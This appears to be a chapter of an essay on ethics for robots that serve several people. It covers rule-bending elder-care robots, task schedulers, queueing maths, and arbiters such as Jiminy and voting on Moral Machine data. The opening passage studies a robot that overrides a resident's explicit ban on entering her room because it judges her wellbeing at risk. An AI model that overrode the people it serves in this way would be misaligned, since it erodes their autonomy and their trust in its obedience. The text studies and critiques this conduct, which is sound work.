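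Ramanayake and Nallur compared three versions of the robot. The rule-following robot stays out of any room the resident has put off limits until she lifts the ban. The utilitarian robot adds up scores for her autonomy, her wellbeing and its own availability, which depends on its battery. The rule-bending robot has the same rules and similar scores, but it also looks up the three most similar cases in a store of expert opinions, which an experienced elder-care practitioner had checked. Its designers set the importance of wellbeing at 9 and of autonomy at 3 on a scale from 1 to 10.

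The table gives results for four of the five cases. Each step lasts 30 seconds, and the step count includes the resident's walk to the bathroom.

| Case | Rule-following robot | Utilitarian robot | Rule-bending robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal visit of 10 minutes | Stays out | Stays out | Stays out |
| Resident never comes out | Stays out | Goes in at step 271 | Goes in at step 43 |
| Visit of 20 minutes | Stays out | Stays out | Goes in at step 43 |
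| Visit of 10 minutes, past emergencies in the bathroom | Stays out | Goes in at step 82 | Goes in at step 23 |

Step 82 is puzzling because a resident who stayed for 10 minutes would have left the bathroom by then. In the remaining case, the robot's battery was at 8%. The utilitarian robot left to charge immediately, while the other two stayed near the resident until step 26. After charging, the rule-bending robot went back to check on her, but the rule-following robot did not.

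Rule bending did best when the resident never came out. The rule-following robot would have left her on the floor indefinitely, and the utilitarian robot went in almost two hours after the rule-bending one. In the 20-minute visit, however, the rule-bending robot walked in on a resident who was fine. Ramanayake and Nallur accept that this violated her autonomy for no gain, yet they count the visit by the resident with past emergencies as a success, although she was fine too. The robot intruded needlessly both times, but both decisions were defensible given what it could know.

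The comparison also puts fixed rules at a disadvantage. Ramanayake and Nallur deliberately gave the rule-following robot incomplete rules, because real rule sets have gaps too. But someone writing SLEEC rules could easily close this gap by adding "unless she has been in there for more than 15 minutes", and the rule-following robot would then have gone in at about the same time as the rule-bending one. The designers had in effect written that exception into the wellbeing score, which turns negative once the robot has lost sight of the resident for more than 15 minutes, the length of an average visit plus one standard deviation.

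A fairer test would use situations that neither the people who wrote the rules nor the expert had foreseen. Similar cases might help the robot there, but they might also mislead it, because even the most similar stored case could be very different. The resident can also no longer be sure that the robot will stay out when she tells it to. If the robot looked after two people, it might break a rule that protected one in order to help the other. None of the five cases involved this situation.

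## A central scheduler for robots that serve many people

Robots that already serve several people put the requests in order and work through them. They seldom compare one person's privacy with another's safety. The software that chooses the order is a *scheduler*, and a scheduler that receives everyone's requests is a central arbiter.

### Queues, priority numbers and timetables

The simplest scheduler is a queue, in which the robot serves people in the order they asked. It uses no information except the time of each request, so it can't prioritize people with greater need.

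Some robots have served the newest request first. Dudek (2021), in *Prudent management of interruptible tasks executed by a service robot*, describes an earlier platform, RAPP, in which any new request made the robot abort its current task immediately. With several users, anyone could cancel someone else's errand by asking for something. Abrupt switching can also be dangerous, for example if the robot has just turned on a cooker.

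Giving each kind of task a priority number improves on both methods. The scheduler serves the highest number first and handles tasks with equal numbers in order of arrival. Dudek programmed a robot called Velma this way in simulation. Velma had one queue for helping people who had fallen and another for fetching objects, and it always served the falls first. A fall could interrupt a fetching task, but tasks of the same kind never interrupted each other. This scheduler follows the order its designer chose and does not optimise anything else.

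CoBot, an office robot from Carnegie Mellon University, instead follows a timetable set by a scheduler. In *Dynamic User Task Scheduling for Mobile Robots*, Coltin, Veloso and Ventura (2011) aimed to let users request its services through a website. Users could have it deliver messages and objects, or use it for telepresence, seeing and talking to people in the building from elsewhere.

Suppose such a robot is free at 10:00 and two people are waiting. Anna asked at 9:50 for a parcel delivery that takes 20 minutes and must be finished by noon. Ben asked at 9:55 for a message delivery that takes 10 minutes and must be finished by 10:15. A queue would put Anna first, and Ben's message would arrive at 10:30, too late. A scheduler that knows the deadlines can avoid conflicts like this one. Here it can put Ben first and still finish Anna's delivery at 10:30.

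If Anna's parcel is due by 10:20, however, one of them must be disappointed, and the result depends on what the scheduler optimises. One common goal is to minimise the total weighted wait:

$$\sum_i w_i\,(t_i - r_i)$$

Here $r_i$ is the time of request $i$, $t_i$ is the time the robot starts on it, and $w_i$ is how much a minute of that person's waiting counts. The robot can do only one task at a time, so for every two requests $i$ and $j$, either

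$$t_j \ge t_i + p_i + d_{ij} \quad\text{or}\quad t_i \ge t_j + p_j + d_{ji},$$

where $p_i$ is the length of task $i$ and $d_{ij}$ is the travel time from the end of $i$ to the start of $j$. *Mixed-integer programming* can solve such problems, which combine continuous quantities (the start times) with yes-or-no choices (whether Ben comes before Anna). STRANDS's *Scheduler*, the documentation of a single-robot scheduler that extends Coltin and colleagues' work, lists this as its method.

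If the travel times are zero and both weights are 1, putting Ben first gives a total wait of 5 + 20 = 25 minutes, and putting Anna first gives 10 + 25 = 35. Ben goes first because his errand is shorter. Anna would go first only if a minute of her waiting counted more than twice as much as a minute of his.

A timetable also has to change when someone stops the robot in the corridor. Sun, Coltin and Veloso studied this problem in a 2013 paper, which Reichert and colleagues count among those that focus on efficiency.

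Larger buildings may have several fleets of robots from different manufacturers. Open-RMF, an open-source fleet manager, coordinates their use of corridors, doors and lifts. Each fleet adds its planned routes to a shared traffic schedule. When two routes clash, the fleets propose alternatives and a separate component, the judge, picks a combination. For a new task, the fleets submit bids that include an estimated cost, and a dispatcher chooses among them. An operator can set the judge to favour an urgent task, but somebody must first label it urgent.

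### A robot that can interrupt its own work

TaskER, a framework that Dudek and Winiarski presented in 2020, lets a robot interrupt one person's task to do another's, then return to the first. Dudek's thesis describes the framework in detail. A component called the *harmoniser* receives the requests and decides which task runs. Each task is a separate program that estimates its own cost and duration, because the estimate can depend on expert knowledge. For example, a robot carrying a delicate object has to move slowly.

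The developer divides every task into stages and marks each as suspendable or blocking. If the harmoniser orders a switch during a blocking stage, the robot finishes that stage first. During a suspendable stage, it runs a short routine that makes the interruption safe. When a fall alarm came while Velma was taking an object off a shelf, it finished grasping the object and set it aside before going to the person.

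Dudek's other robot, a TIAGo, had two kinds of task. It could guide someone to a place or check on someone who had probably fallen. A fall always interrupted guiding. Between two tasks of the same kind, the harmoniser compared the cost of switching with the cost of waiting:

$$C_{\text{switch}} = c_{\text{new}} + c'_{\text{current}} + r_{\text{current}}\,T_{\text{new}}$$

$$C_{\text{wait}} = c_{\text{current}} + c'_{\text{new}} + r_{\text{new}}\,T_{\text{current}}$$

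In the first line, $c_{\text{new}}$ is the cost of doing the new task now, $c'_{\text{current}}$ is the cost of finishing the current task afterwards, and the last term is the rate at which the current task's cost changes during the delay, multiplied by the length of the new task. The second line has the corresponding terms for the opposite order. The robot switches only if $C_{\text{switch}} < 0.9\,C_{\text{wait}}$.

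If waiting has a cost of 18, for example, the threshold is 0.9 × 18 = 16.2, so the robot switches at a cost of 16 but not at 17. The factor of 0.9 serves the same purpose as the margin that could have kept Winfield's rescue robot from switching back and forth between two people.

The TIAGo's simulated test involved four people. Dudek gives the times as clock readings, which are presumably in seconds.

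| Clock | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2450 | The robot sets off to guide John |
| 2509 | The harmoniser decides that Alice, who also needs guiding, should come first |
| 2519 | John has walked closer to his destination, so the harmoniser decides to return to him |
| 2527 | The robot resumes John's task |
| 2540 | An alarm reports that Peter has fallen, and the robot stops guiding John |
| 2570 | The robot starts on Peter's task |
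| 2593 | Sara has also fallen, and the harmoniser switches to her |
| 2602 | The robot learns that Peter is fine and drops his task |

After checking on Sara, the robot went back to John, apologised for the delay and finished guiding him. Alice's request came last, although the harmoniser had at one point ranked it ahead of John's.

The robot changed course twice within 18 seconds because John had moved. The 30-second delay between Peter's alarm and the start of his task is more worrying. During that time the robot apologised to John, asked him to stop following and stored his position, which saved John a pointless walk but delayed help for a person on the floor.

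The robot responds to any reported fall before any guiding request, even if the report is a false alarm. Between two falls, it favors the nearer one, which helps it reach people quickly but doesn't account for who is more badly hurt.

For guiding, the cost is supposed to reflect how comfortable the person is. Dudek gives this formula:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{w_{\text{stand}}}{t_{\text{stand}}} + \frac{w_{\text{sit}}}{t_{\text{sit}}}$$

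The times are how long the person will have stood and sat between making the request and the end of the task. The weights depend on the person's health, and a lower cost means a more urgent task. The formula sensibly gives priority to someone who has been standing for a long time. But it can give the wrong answer when the harmoniser adds up costs to compare two orders. Suppose John's errand takes 2 minutes and Alice's takes 10, both stand throughout, and both have a weight of 1. In a simplified comparison that counts only standing, putting John first costs 1/2 + 1/12 = 0.58, while putting Alice first costs 1/10 + 1/12 = 0.18. Putting Alice first has the lower cost, even though they stand for a total of 22 minutes instead of 14.

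The test run doesn't fit the formula either. Dudek reports that the cost of John's task fell as he got closer to his destination, but the formula gives shorter tasks a higher cost. Perhaps the fractions in the thesis are upside down. Inverting them would fix the mismatch, but because the harmoniser picks the waiting task with the lowest cost, someone who had already waited a long time would then fall behind newcomers with short errands.

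The harmoniser ran its decision procedure more than 80 times in the simulated scenario, and Dudek staged a similar scenario with a real TIAGo and real people. These tests show that the robot can switch tasks and resume them. They don't compare its task order with another scheduler's, and the people involved weren't asked what they thought of it. *A framework for training and benchmarking of algorithms scheduling robot tasks* (Dudek, Giełdowski and Winiarski, 2024) later provided a way to compare schedulers.

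Reichert and colleagues criticize scheduling methods for leaving out ethics. This is a little unfair to TaskER, because its developer decided that falls come before guiding and that a person's health affects the penalty for standing. Both are judgments about whose need matters more. The criticism is fair with regard to the users, who had no say in either judgment.

### What priority does to waiting times

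A priority rule looks generous to the people it favours, but its cost to everyone else is easy to underestimate. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the average wait for each priority class:

$$W_k = \frac{W_0}{(1 - s_{k-1})(1 - s_k)}$$

$W_k$ is the average wait for class $k$, where class 1 is the most urgent. $W_0$ is the expected remaining time of the errand in progress when a new request arrives, counted as zero if the robot is idle. $s_k$ is the share of the robot's time that classes 1 to $k$ take up, and $s_0 = 0$.

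Suppose urgent requests take up 60% of the robot's time and ordinary ones 30%. An urgent user waits for the errand in progress and for the urgent requests already in the queue. Those requests add up to 0.6 times the average urgent wait, so

$$W_1 = W_0 + 0.6\,W_1 = 2.5\,W_0.$$

An ordinary user waits for the errand in progress, the urgent requests already there and the earlier ordinary requests. New urgent requests also keep arriving and going ahead. Together these give

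$$W_2 = W_0 + 0.6\,W_1 + 0.3\,W_2 + 0.6\,W_2 = 25\,W_0.$$

Under first come, first served, everyone would wait $W_0/(1-0.9) = 10\,W_0$. The priority rule cuts the wait for urgent requests to a quarter of that and makes the wait for ordinary ones two and a half times as long.

If every errand takes exactly 4 minutes, 90% of new requests arrive while the robot is busy, with an average of 2 minutes left on its current errand, so $W_0$ is 1.8 minutes. The table compares the average delay under this rule and some alternatives, in minutes beyond the errand's own 4.

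| Arrangement | Urgent users | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|
| One robot, first come, first served | 18 | 18 |
| One robot, urgent requests first | 4.5 | 45 |
| One robot, urgent requests first and able to interrupt | 3 | 51 |
| Two robots, each with half the requests, first come, first served | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Two robots, each with half the requests, urgent first | 1.3 | 2.3 |

Interrupting saves the urgent users 1.5 minutes and delays the ordinary users by 6 minutes. These figures hold only if switching takes no time and the robot resumes the errand exactly where it stopped, so a robot that takes time to apologise would do worse.

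Adding a second robot shortens waits far more than any priority rule does. With two robots and a plain queue, even ordinary users wait less than urgent users do with priority on a single robot. The hospital therefore settles much of the conflict between its patients when it decides how many robots to buy.

The formula depends on several assumptions:

- One robot does one errand at a time and finishes it before starting the next.
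- Requests arrive at random and independently of one another.
- The length of an errand doesn't depend on when the robot does it.
- Within a class, the robot serves people in order of arrival.
- Nobody gives up, and the requests together take up less than all of the robot's time.

Some of these assumptions fail in a hospital. Patients ask for things at the same times of day, and the travel time to one patient depends on whom the robot visited before. The exact figures will therefore be wrong for a real ward. But priority still hurts ordinary users, who wait behind both the urgent requests already in the queue and those that arrive later, and neither effect depends on the exact assumptions.

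The formula also shows why people shouldn't be free to label their own requests. Suppose two thirds of the ordinary requests are relabelled as urgent, so that urgent requests take up 80% of the robot's time and ordinary ones 10%. The average wait rises to 9 minutes for urgent users and 90 for ordinary users. Both waits double, although the robot has no more work. A user still gains by relabelling a request, since 9 minutes is much shorter than the original ordinary wait of 45, but each user who does so makes the others wait longer.

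### Requests that never reach the front

An ordinary request may wait indefinitely because more urgent ones keep arriving, which computer scientists call *starvation*. If urgent requests take up all of the robot's time, ordinary users never get served. If they take up less, the average wait can be finite, but some people will still wait a very long time. Alice lost her place to John and then to two people who had fallen, and a third fall would have delayed her again.

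The usual remedy is *ageing*, which raises a request's priority as it waits. Suppose urgent requests start with 10 points and ordinary ones with 0, and every request gains a point every 3 minutes. A patient asks for water at 2:00. If an urgent request arrives at 2:20, then at 2:30 it has about 13 points and the water request has 10, so the robot does the urgent one first. If the urgent request arrives at 2:40 instead, then at 2:45 it has fewer than 12 points and the water request has 15, so the robot brings the water first.

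If all requests age at the same rate, urgent ones get a head start in the queue. Ten points are worth 30 minutes of waiting, so the robot treats each urgent request as if the user had made it 30 minutes earlier. Only urgent requests made in the half hour after 2:00 can get ahead of the patient's request for water, so that request can't wait forever unless the whole queue keeps growing.

Somebody has to pay for this protection. As long as urgent and ordinary errands take equally long on average and the robot never sits idle while someone is waiting, changing the order only moves waiting from one group to the other. In the example with one robot,

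$$0.6\,W_{\text{urgent}} + 0.3\,W_{\text{ordinary}} = 9\,W_0,$$

whatever the order, provided that the robot finishes each errand it starts. If ageing reduces the ordinary wait from 45 minutes to 27, the urgent wait rises from 4.5 minutes to 13.5. Each minute off the ordinary wait adds half a minute to the urgent one.

Ageing also gives up lexical priority, because a request that has waited long enough can outrank a more urgent one. That may be right for a patient who needs help with a meal, but it would also let a request for a glass of water outrank a cardiac arrest. Designers can prevent this by keeping emergencies in a class that no other request can age into. Ordinary requests could then go unserved again during a long run of emergencies, but few people would object to the reason.

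Choosing 30 minutes rather than 10 or 60 is a judgment about how much waiting an urgent need should outweigh.

### How people judge a robot that leaves them

People may accept a delay more readily if they know the reason for it. *You're delaying my task?!* (Carter, Hiatt and Rosenthal, 2022) examines how the order of a robot's tasks and its motive for that order affect people's opinions of it. According to Reichert and colleagues, this and a related user study found that people are more willing to accept an interruption when the robot presents it as helping another user. They add that practical matters, such as the length of the detour, also affected people's opinions in Carter and colleagues' study.

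A robot that leaves its task without explaining why may look incompetent. *Human Perceptions of a Curious Robot* (2020) reports three online surveys in which a total of 264 people watched videos of a robot doing things unrelated to its task. They saw these actions as signs of curiosity, but also thought they made the robot less competent. A patient whose robot turns round halfway to the pharmacy sees much the same behaviour, even if the robot is on its way to an emergency. The surveys may understate how such a patient would react, because the people watching the videos weren't waiting for the robot to bring them anything.

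In its apology, the TIAGo told John that it had received another important task, which gave him a reason for the delay without revealing anything about Peter. A fuller explanation might work better, but it could disclose another user's medical condition, which Reichert and colleagues want to keep private from other users.

A hospital shouldn't assume that the order is fair because people accept it. People would presumably accept a delay just as readily if the robot falsely told them that another patient needed help, and they could reject a justified delay if the robot explained it badly. Hospitals can use studies of this kind to learn how to explain a delay, but not to decide who should wait.

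### When the arbiter has a queue of its own

A central arbiter can also cause delays, particularly if it is a person. Suppose a hospital's robots send their difficult conflicts to one member of staff, who needs a minute for each. By the formula for a simple queue, if 30 conflicts an hour arrive at random, a robot waits half a minute on average before she turns to its case. At 57 an hour, the average wait is nine and a half minutes, although she is still free 5% of the time. Above 60 an hour, the backlog grows for as long as the rush lasts. If 90 conflicts arrive in an hour, about 30 are left at the end, and the last of them waits another half hour.

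Rushes of requests are likely because a single event can affect every robot at once. If a lift breaks down, all the robots that planned to use it need a new decision within minutes. The assumption that requests arrive independently fails during a rush, and staffing based on average demand will then be too low.

Shoham and Tennenholtz's worry about an arbiter overwhelmed by pleas is therefore well founded, but it concerns capacity. Hiring a second member of staff would shorten the queue without changing whose request wins. Neither a backlog nor its clearance shows whether the arbiter is using the right standard to choose between patients. The same is true of more ambitious arbiters that reason about moral norms.

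Dudek's design avoids part of the problem by giving each robot its own harmoniser, so a rush of requests to one robot doesn't delay another's decisions. However, no harmoniser has information about the whole ward. A hospital could instead keep the central office and have robots use a fallback rule, such as first come, first served, when no answer comes within, say, two minutes. On a quiet day, the member of staff would then decide nearly every difficult case. During a rush, most robots would use the fallback rule, so the hospital should choose it as carefully as it chooses the member of staff.

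## A central arbiter that combines several parties' moral views

A staff member who settles conflicts for a ward's robots needs a standard for choosing, and patients, managers and regulators may disagree about what it should be. Two research designs use software as a central arbiter to combine their views. One, Jiminy, turns each party's views into arguments and works out which can be accepted together. The other learns people's preferences from their answers to moral dilemmas and then holds a simulated vote.

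### A house that detects marijuana

*Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) describes a smart home with cameras and air sensors that detects marijuana in a teenager's room. Possession is illegal where the family lives. The home can do nothing, tell the parents, or tell the parents and call the police.

The design has three *stakeholders*, or parties whose views count: the family, the manufacturer and the legal system. Each supplies *norms*, such as "if a child behaves badly, alert his parents", and each norm serves one or more values. The software chains norms and observations into five arguments.

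| Argument | Source | Conclusion and reasons | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Parents | Don't call the police. Smoking marijuana is bad behaviour, parents should hear of bad behaviour, and once they have, the police needn't. | Health, responsibility, autonomy |
| B | Law | Call the police. A minor who smokes marijuana breaks the law, and the police should hear of illegal behaviour. | Health, legality |
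| C | Manufacturer | Don't call the police. The company should do good to its customers, so it shouldn't report them unless the law requires it. | Good to consumers, privacy |
| D | Child | Smoking for a medical purpose doesn't count as illegal. | None |
| E | Observation | The smoking is recreational. | None |

A and B attack each other because their conclusions are incompatible, and so do B and C. D instead attacks B's inference from "he is smoking" to "he is breaking the law". E attacks D with the claim that the purpose is not medical.

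The software looks for sets of arguments in which no member attacks another and, if an outside argument attacks a member, some member attacks that argument in return. A set that meets these conditions and cannot be enlarged without breaking them is a *preferred extension*. The two preferred extensions here are {B, E}, which means calling the police, and {A, C, E}, which means not calling them. D belongs to neither, because E attacks it and nothing attacks E.

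If the observation had shown a medical purpose, E would drop out, leaving only {A, C, D}. The house would not call the police, and nobody would have to decide whether the law matters more than the family. With recreational smoking, however, the arguments alone leave a tie. Liao and colleagues break it by ranking the values, from highest to lowest: legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good to consumers and health.

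They offer two ways to compare sets of values. Under the "democratic" principle, one set is at least as good as another if, for every value in the other set, it contains a value that ranks at least as high. {B, E} wins because it contains legality, so the house calls the police. The "elitist" principle in effect compares the lowest-ranked value in each set. That value is health in both, so the tie remains.

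When values are ranked in a single order, as they are here, the democratic principle compares only the highest value on each side. Responsibility, privacy, autonomy and good to consumers together can't outweigh legality. This is lexical priority, so the arbiter decides the case by a fixed priority rule. A ranking with privacy at the top would have kept the police out. Liao and colleagues expect certification authorities to supply such rankings, though they suggest that users of less critical systems could be free to set their own.

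The manufacturer's argument should arguably have been ruled out, because it forbids reporting customers unless the law requires it, and in the example the law does require it.

### Four attempts at an agreement

The later version of Jiminy has no fixed ranking of values. Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, illustrate it with a smart speaker that records its users and comes across a threat to many lives. The stakeholders supply these norms:

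- **Law:** The speaker must obey the law. A company doing business in Norway must comply with the GDPR, the European data protection regulation.
- **Household:** A device that collects data should protect its users' privacy. A device that discovers a grave danger should report it.
- **Manufacturer:** In a grave danger, the speaker should collect data without asking permission. Registration in Norway counts as doing business there.

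The system makes up to four attempts to find recommendations that don't conflict.

| Level | What the system considers | What it recommends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each stakeholder's arguments separately | Obey the law (law), protect privacy (household), or collect data without permission (manufacturer) |
| 2 | All these arguments together | Collect data without permission and report the threat, or protect privacy |
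| 3 | New arguments that combine different stakeholders' norms | Obey the law, report the threat and comply with the GDPR; or collect data without permission and report the threat; or protect privacy and comply with the GDPR |
| 4 | The same arguments, with a ranking of stakeholders | Obey the law, report the threat and comply with the GDPR |

At level 3, the manufacturer's norm about registration combines with the law's norm about the GDPR to produce a duty that neither stakeholder's norms could produce alone. Here the new duty makes matters worse by leaving three options instead of two. Combining norms can also help. If the law instead permitted companies in Norway not to protect privacy, level 3 would remove every conflict, and the speaker would obey the law and report the threat.

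The ranking at level 4 depends on the situation. The law outranks the manufacturer whenever the speaker collects data. The household outranks the law unless there is a grave danger, in which case the law comes first. A safeguard prevents stakeholders from triggering a ranking in their own favour just by asserting their view of the situation.

The final recommendation is odd because it has the speaker comply with the GDPR but not protect its users' privacy, even though protecting privacy is much of what the GDPR is for. This happens because the example lists obeying the law and protecting privacy as incompatible. The software takes that list as given, so it can't detect the mistake.

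The ranking also treats the law as one party among several rather than as a limit on the others. A household could therefore override just laws as well as unjust ones.

Level 4 is itself a fixed priority rule with exceptions, and Liao and colleagues assume that someone has already written it. Autili and colleagues object to a design that appears to be Jiminy because its rules are predefined, while people's values change. In an extended abstract of *The Jiminy Advisor*, Liao, Pardo and colleagues consider a related question, which is why designers who must identify the sensitive situations beforehand shouldn't settle them all before release. They answer that stakeholders can join or leave during a device's lifetime, and that Jiminy keeps track of who supported which decision. This partly meets Autili and colleagues' objection, but someone still has to update the norms, which is too slow for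 a patient who changes her mind that day.

If a conflict remains after all four levels, one option is to let the device choose for itself. Some researchers think a machine shouldn't act where people disagree about what is right, but Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that not acting is also a moral decision. If the smart home did nothing until everyone agreed, the police would never hear of the marijuana, the outcome the parents and the manufacturer wanted.

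### Learning from a million people's answers

Ordinary people may find it hard to write down their norms, but they can usually say which of two outcomes they prefer. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) used answers from Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors a self-driving car whose brakes have failed and asks which of two groups should die. The data contained 18,254,285 answers from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each.

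After collecting the answers, the researchers estimated a model of each person's preferences. The model describes an outcome $x$ by 23 numbers, such as how many elderly men die and whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians. Each person has a list of weights $\beta$, one for each number. Multiplying the weights by the numbers and adding them up gives the outcome a score, $\beta \cdot x$. The chance that the person chooses $x$ over $z$ is

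$$P(x \text{ over } z) = \Phi\big(\beta \cdot (x - z)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $x$ scores 1 point more than $z$, for example, the person chooses $x$ about 84% of the time.

Next, they averaged everyone's weights into a single list. In an emergency, the car would use the average weights to score the outcomes and pick the one with the highest score. It would do this only if it had no technical way to avoid the choice and the law didn't settle it, so the vote is confined to soft ethics. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that under their model, the top-scoring outcome is a winner under any voting rule that treats all options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support. They therefore didn't have to choose among the usual voting rules.

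Averaging can still give a different result from a vote. Suppose one person's weights favour $x$ over $z$ by 3 points, and two others' favour $z$ by 1 point each. The average favours $x$ by $(3 - 1 - 1)/3 = 0.33$ points, although two of the three people prefer $z$. Noothigattu and colleagues compared the average model with a vote among the individual models on 3,000 test dilemmas. The two methods chose the same winner in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of those with ten.

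Those percentages don't show that the system predicts what real people would choose. Nobody knows how the 1.3 million would have voted on the test dilemmas, so Noothigattu and colleagues could test the individual models only on invented voters. With 30 answers per voter, the system picked the right winner 84.3% of the time, and with 100, it did so 92.4% of the time. The Moral Machine visitors gave far fewer answers, and 14 answers are not enough to determine 23 weights. Kim and colleagues later improved the predictions by assuming that people's weights come from a common distribution, so each person's answers help estimate everyone else's weights.

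Other projects deal with choices closer to a hospital's. Lee and colleagues worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity, to apply the approach to deciding which of several hundred organisations should receive a food donation. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the models of these voters predicted about 90% of their choices. Freedman and colleagues asked 289 people to compare eight types of kidney patient. The researchers used the answers only to choose among plans that gave kidneys to the maximum number of patients, so moral preferences could never reduce the number of transplants.

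*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) looks for the methods of combining opinions that come closest to an approximate "ground-truth" ethical principle. But people who disagree about the principle will also disagree about which method comes closest.

Averaging moral views can override a minority's preferences. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) gives an example of two people who both want fewer deaths but disagree about whether to sacrifice pedestrians or passengers. Suppose 60% of voters give sparing pedestrians a weight of +1 and 40% give it −1. The average is +0.2, so the majority's preference decides whenever two outcomes are otherwise equal. A car may never face such a choice, or only once, but a ward robot chooses between the same patients every day, and a minority among them could lose every time.

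### When majorities go round in a circle

Some problems affect almost any arbiter that combines people's rankings, however good its data. Suppose a patients' representative, a nurse and a ward manager vote on which of three requests a robot should carry out first.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' representative | Meal | Wheelchair | Blanket |
| Nurse | Wheelchair | Blanket | Meal |
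| Manager | Blanket | Meal | Wheelchair |

The meal beats the wheelchair, the wheelchair beats the blanket, and the blanket beats the meal, each by two votes to one. The majority's preferences form a cycle even though each voter's ranking is consistent. A robot that always switched to whatever task a majority preferred to its current one would never finish anything. Unlike Winfield's rescue robot, it would dither even with perfect information.

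Voting in rounds would end the circle, but it would give whoever sets the order of the votes power over the result. If the first vote is between the wheelchair and the blanket, the wheelchair wins and then loses to the meal. If the first vote is between the meal and the wheelchair, the meal wins and then loses to the blanket.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that such trouble is unavoidable. Suppose at least two people rank at least three options, and a method has to combine their rankings into a collective one. No method can meet all of these conditions:

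- It produces a complete and consistent ranking, whatever rankings people submit.
- If everyone ranks one option above another, the collective ranking does too.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always prevail.

An arbiter that meets the other conditions must therefore sometimes let a third request affect the order of two others. Noothigattu and colleagues give an example that uses the Borda count, a rule that awards points for each place in a ranking. Suppose half the voters rank five requests in the order x, u, v, y, w and the other half in the order y, w, x, u, v. With 4 points for first place down to 0 for last, x averages 3 and y 2.5, so the robot does x first. Then the patients who asked for u and v cancel. Places among the three remaining requests are worth 2, 1 and 0 points, so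 x averages 1 and y 1.5, and y now goes first even though no voter changed their mind about x and y. On a ward where requests come and go all day, the patient who made request x would find this hard to accept.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem in the 1970s. It applies to any rule that picks a single winner without using chance, accepts any ranking, and lets at least three options win under some set of votes. If such a rule has no dictator, in at least one situation somebody can get a result she prefers by submitting a false ranking.

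For example, suppose the ward uses the Borda count, with 2, 1 or 0 points, and settles ties by first come, first served. Two voters rank the meal first, the wheelchair second and the blanket third. The nurse prefers the wheelchair, then the meal, then the blanket. The meal wins by 5 points to 4. If the nurse falsely puts the meal last, the meal and the wheelchair have 4 points each, and the wheelchair wins if that request came in first. The theorem doesn't show that people will lie, or that they will know enough about the other votes to profit from it. But the arbiter can't simply assume that the rankings it receives are sincere. (Software that negotiates for its users has a similar problem.)

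### Ways round the theorems

Both theorems apply only when there are at least three options. If only two patients are competing for a robot, a majority vote can't produce a cycle, and nobody gains by voting against her own preference. Many conflicts between users involve only two options.

With more options, the theorems assume that people may rank them in any order, but sometimes their rankings follow a pattern. Suppose the ward is choosing how long an ordinary request must wait before it outranks a new urgent one. If everyone has a favourite time and likes other times less the further they are from it, majorities can't prefer one time to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. With favourites of 10, 30 and 60 minutes, 30 beats each of the others in a majority vote. If the arbiter always picks the middle answer, nobody gains by lying either. Someone who wants 60 minutes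 but says 600 still gets 30. This method works well for setting a number in a rule, but it helps less in choosing among requests for a meal, a wheelchair and a blanket, which have no natural order.

Arrow's theorem is also about rankings, which omit how much people care. Suppose the three voters whose rankings formed the circle instead give each request a score out of 10.

| Voter | Meal | Wheelchair | Blanket |
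|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' representative | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Nurse | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Manager | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 15 | 19 | 12 |

The wheelchair wins, and the circle is gone because totals can always be put in order. The voting system for cars avoids circles in the same way. Adding scores assumes that one person's 10 means as much as another's. Scoring doesn't stop people from lying, either. The manager likes the wheelchair least, and she could make the meal win with 20 points by raising her score for it from 5 to 10. A more general result by Gibbard shows that scoring systems can't avoid this problem entirely.

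The remaining option is to choose which condition to break. Jiminy's fourth level has something close to a dictator, though a different one in different circumstances. When the speaker collects data and finds a grave danger, the law outranks both other parties. A ward could instead use majority votes and fall back on first come, first served when they produce no winner. If three voters ranked three requests at random, this would happen in only 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or about 6%. That is probably acceptable for most wards, and the theorems are a weak reason to reject central arbiters as such.

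### Failures, private data and explanations

A central arbiter can be a single point of failure. If a ward's robots depend on one server for every decision, a crash stops them all. Neither of these designs needs such a server, because Jiminy is a component of the device it advises and a car would need only a copy of the average weights. Their more serious risk is that every copy contains the same mistake. If someone encodes a law wrongly, every smart home with that version will call the police when it shouldn't.

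The two designs differ in how much private information they gather. Jiminy needs information about what is happening in the teenager's room, and a ward's arbiter would need information about who is ill and how badly. Jiminy also opens each stakeholder's norms to public scrutiny. That is desirable for a manufacturer's norms, but a family may not want strangers to read its views on drugs. The voting system needs individual answers only until it has computed the average, and could then delete them. An average over a million people reveals almost nothing about any one of them, but if only two patients share a room, either could work out the other's weights from the average and her own.

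Central arbiters carry these risks, but they are consistent, and Jiminy can also show how it reached a decision. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) suggests that arguments make logical reasoning easier to explain because they convey a sense of cause and effect. The smart home could tell the parents that it called the police because the law requires it, that it rejected the child's defence because the smoking was recreational, and that it ranked legality above their autonomy. The parents could then complain to their representatives about the law, or to whoever set the ranking. The voting system can explain a decision only with a list of average weights, and none of the 1.3 million voters is answerable for them.

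### Who gets a say

Someone decided whom to represent in the smart home before the software compared any arguments. The child isn't a separate stakeholder. His argument about medical use is part of the family's norms, along with his parents' wish to handle the matter themselves. No stakeholder represents his younger sister, who may want the smoking to stop, or visitors whom the cameras record.

Liao and colleagues deliberately avoid deciding by majority. The example shows that under majority voting, whoever chose the voters could decide the case. With one vote each, the family and the manufacturer would outvote the law two to one, and the house wouldn't call the police. If the police and the courts had separate votes, the result would be a tie. If the child then got a vote too, the police would probably lose three to two.

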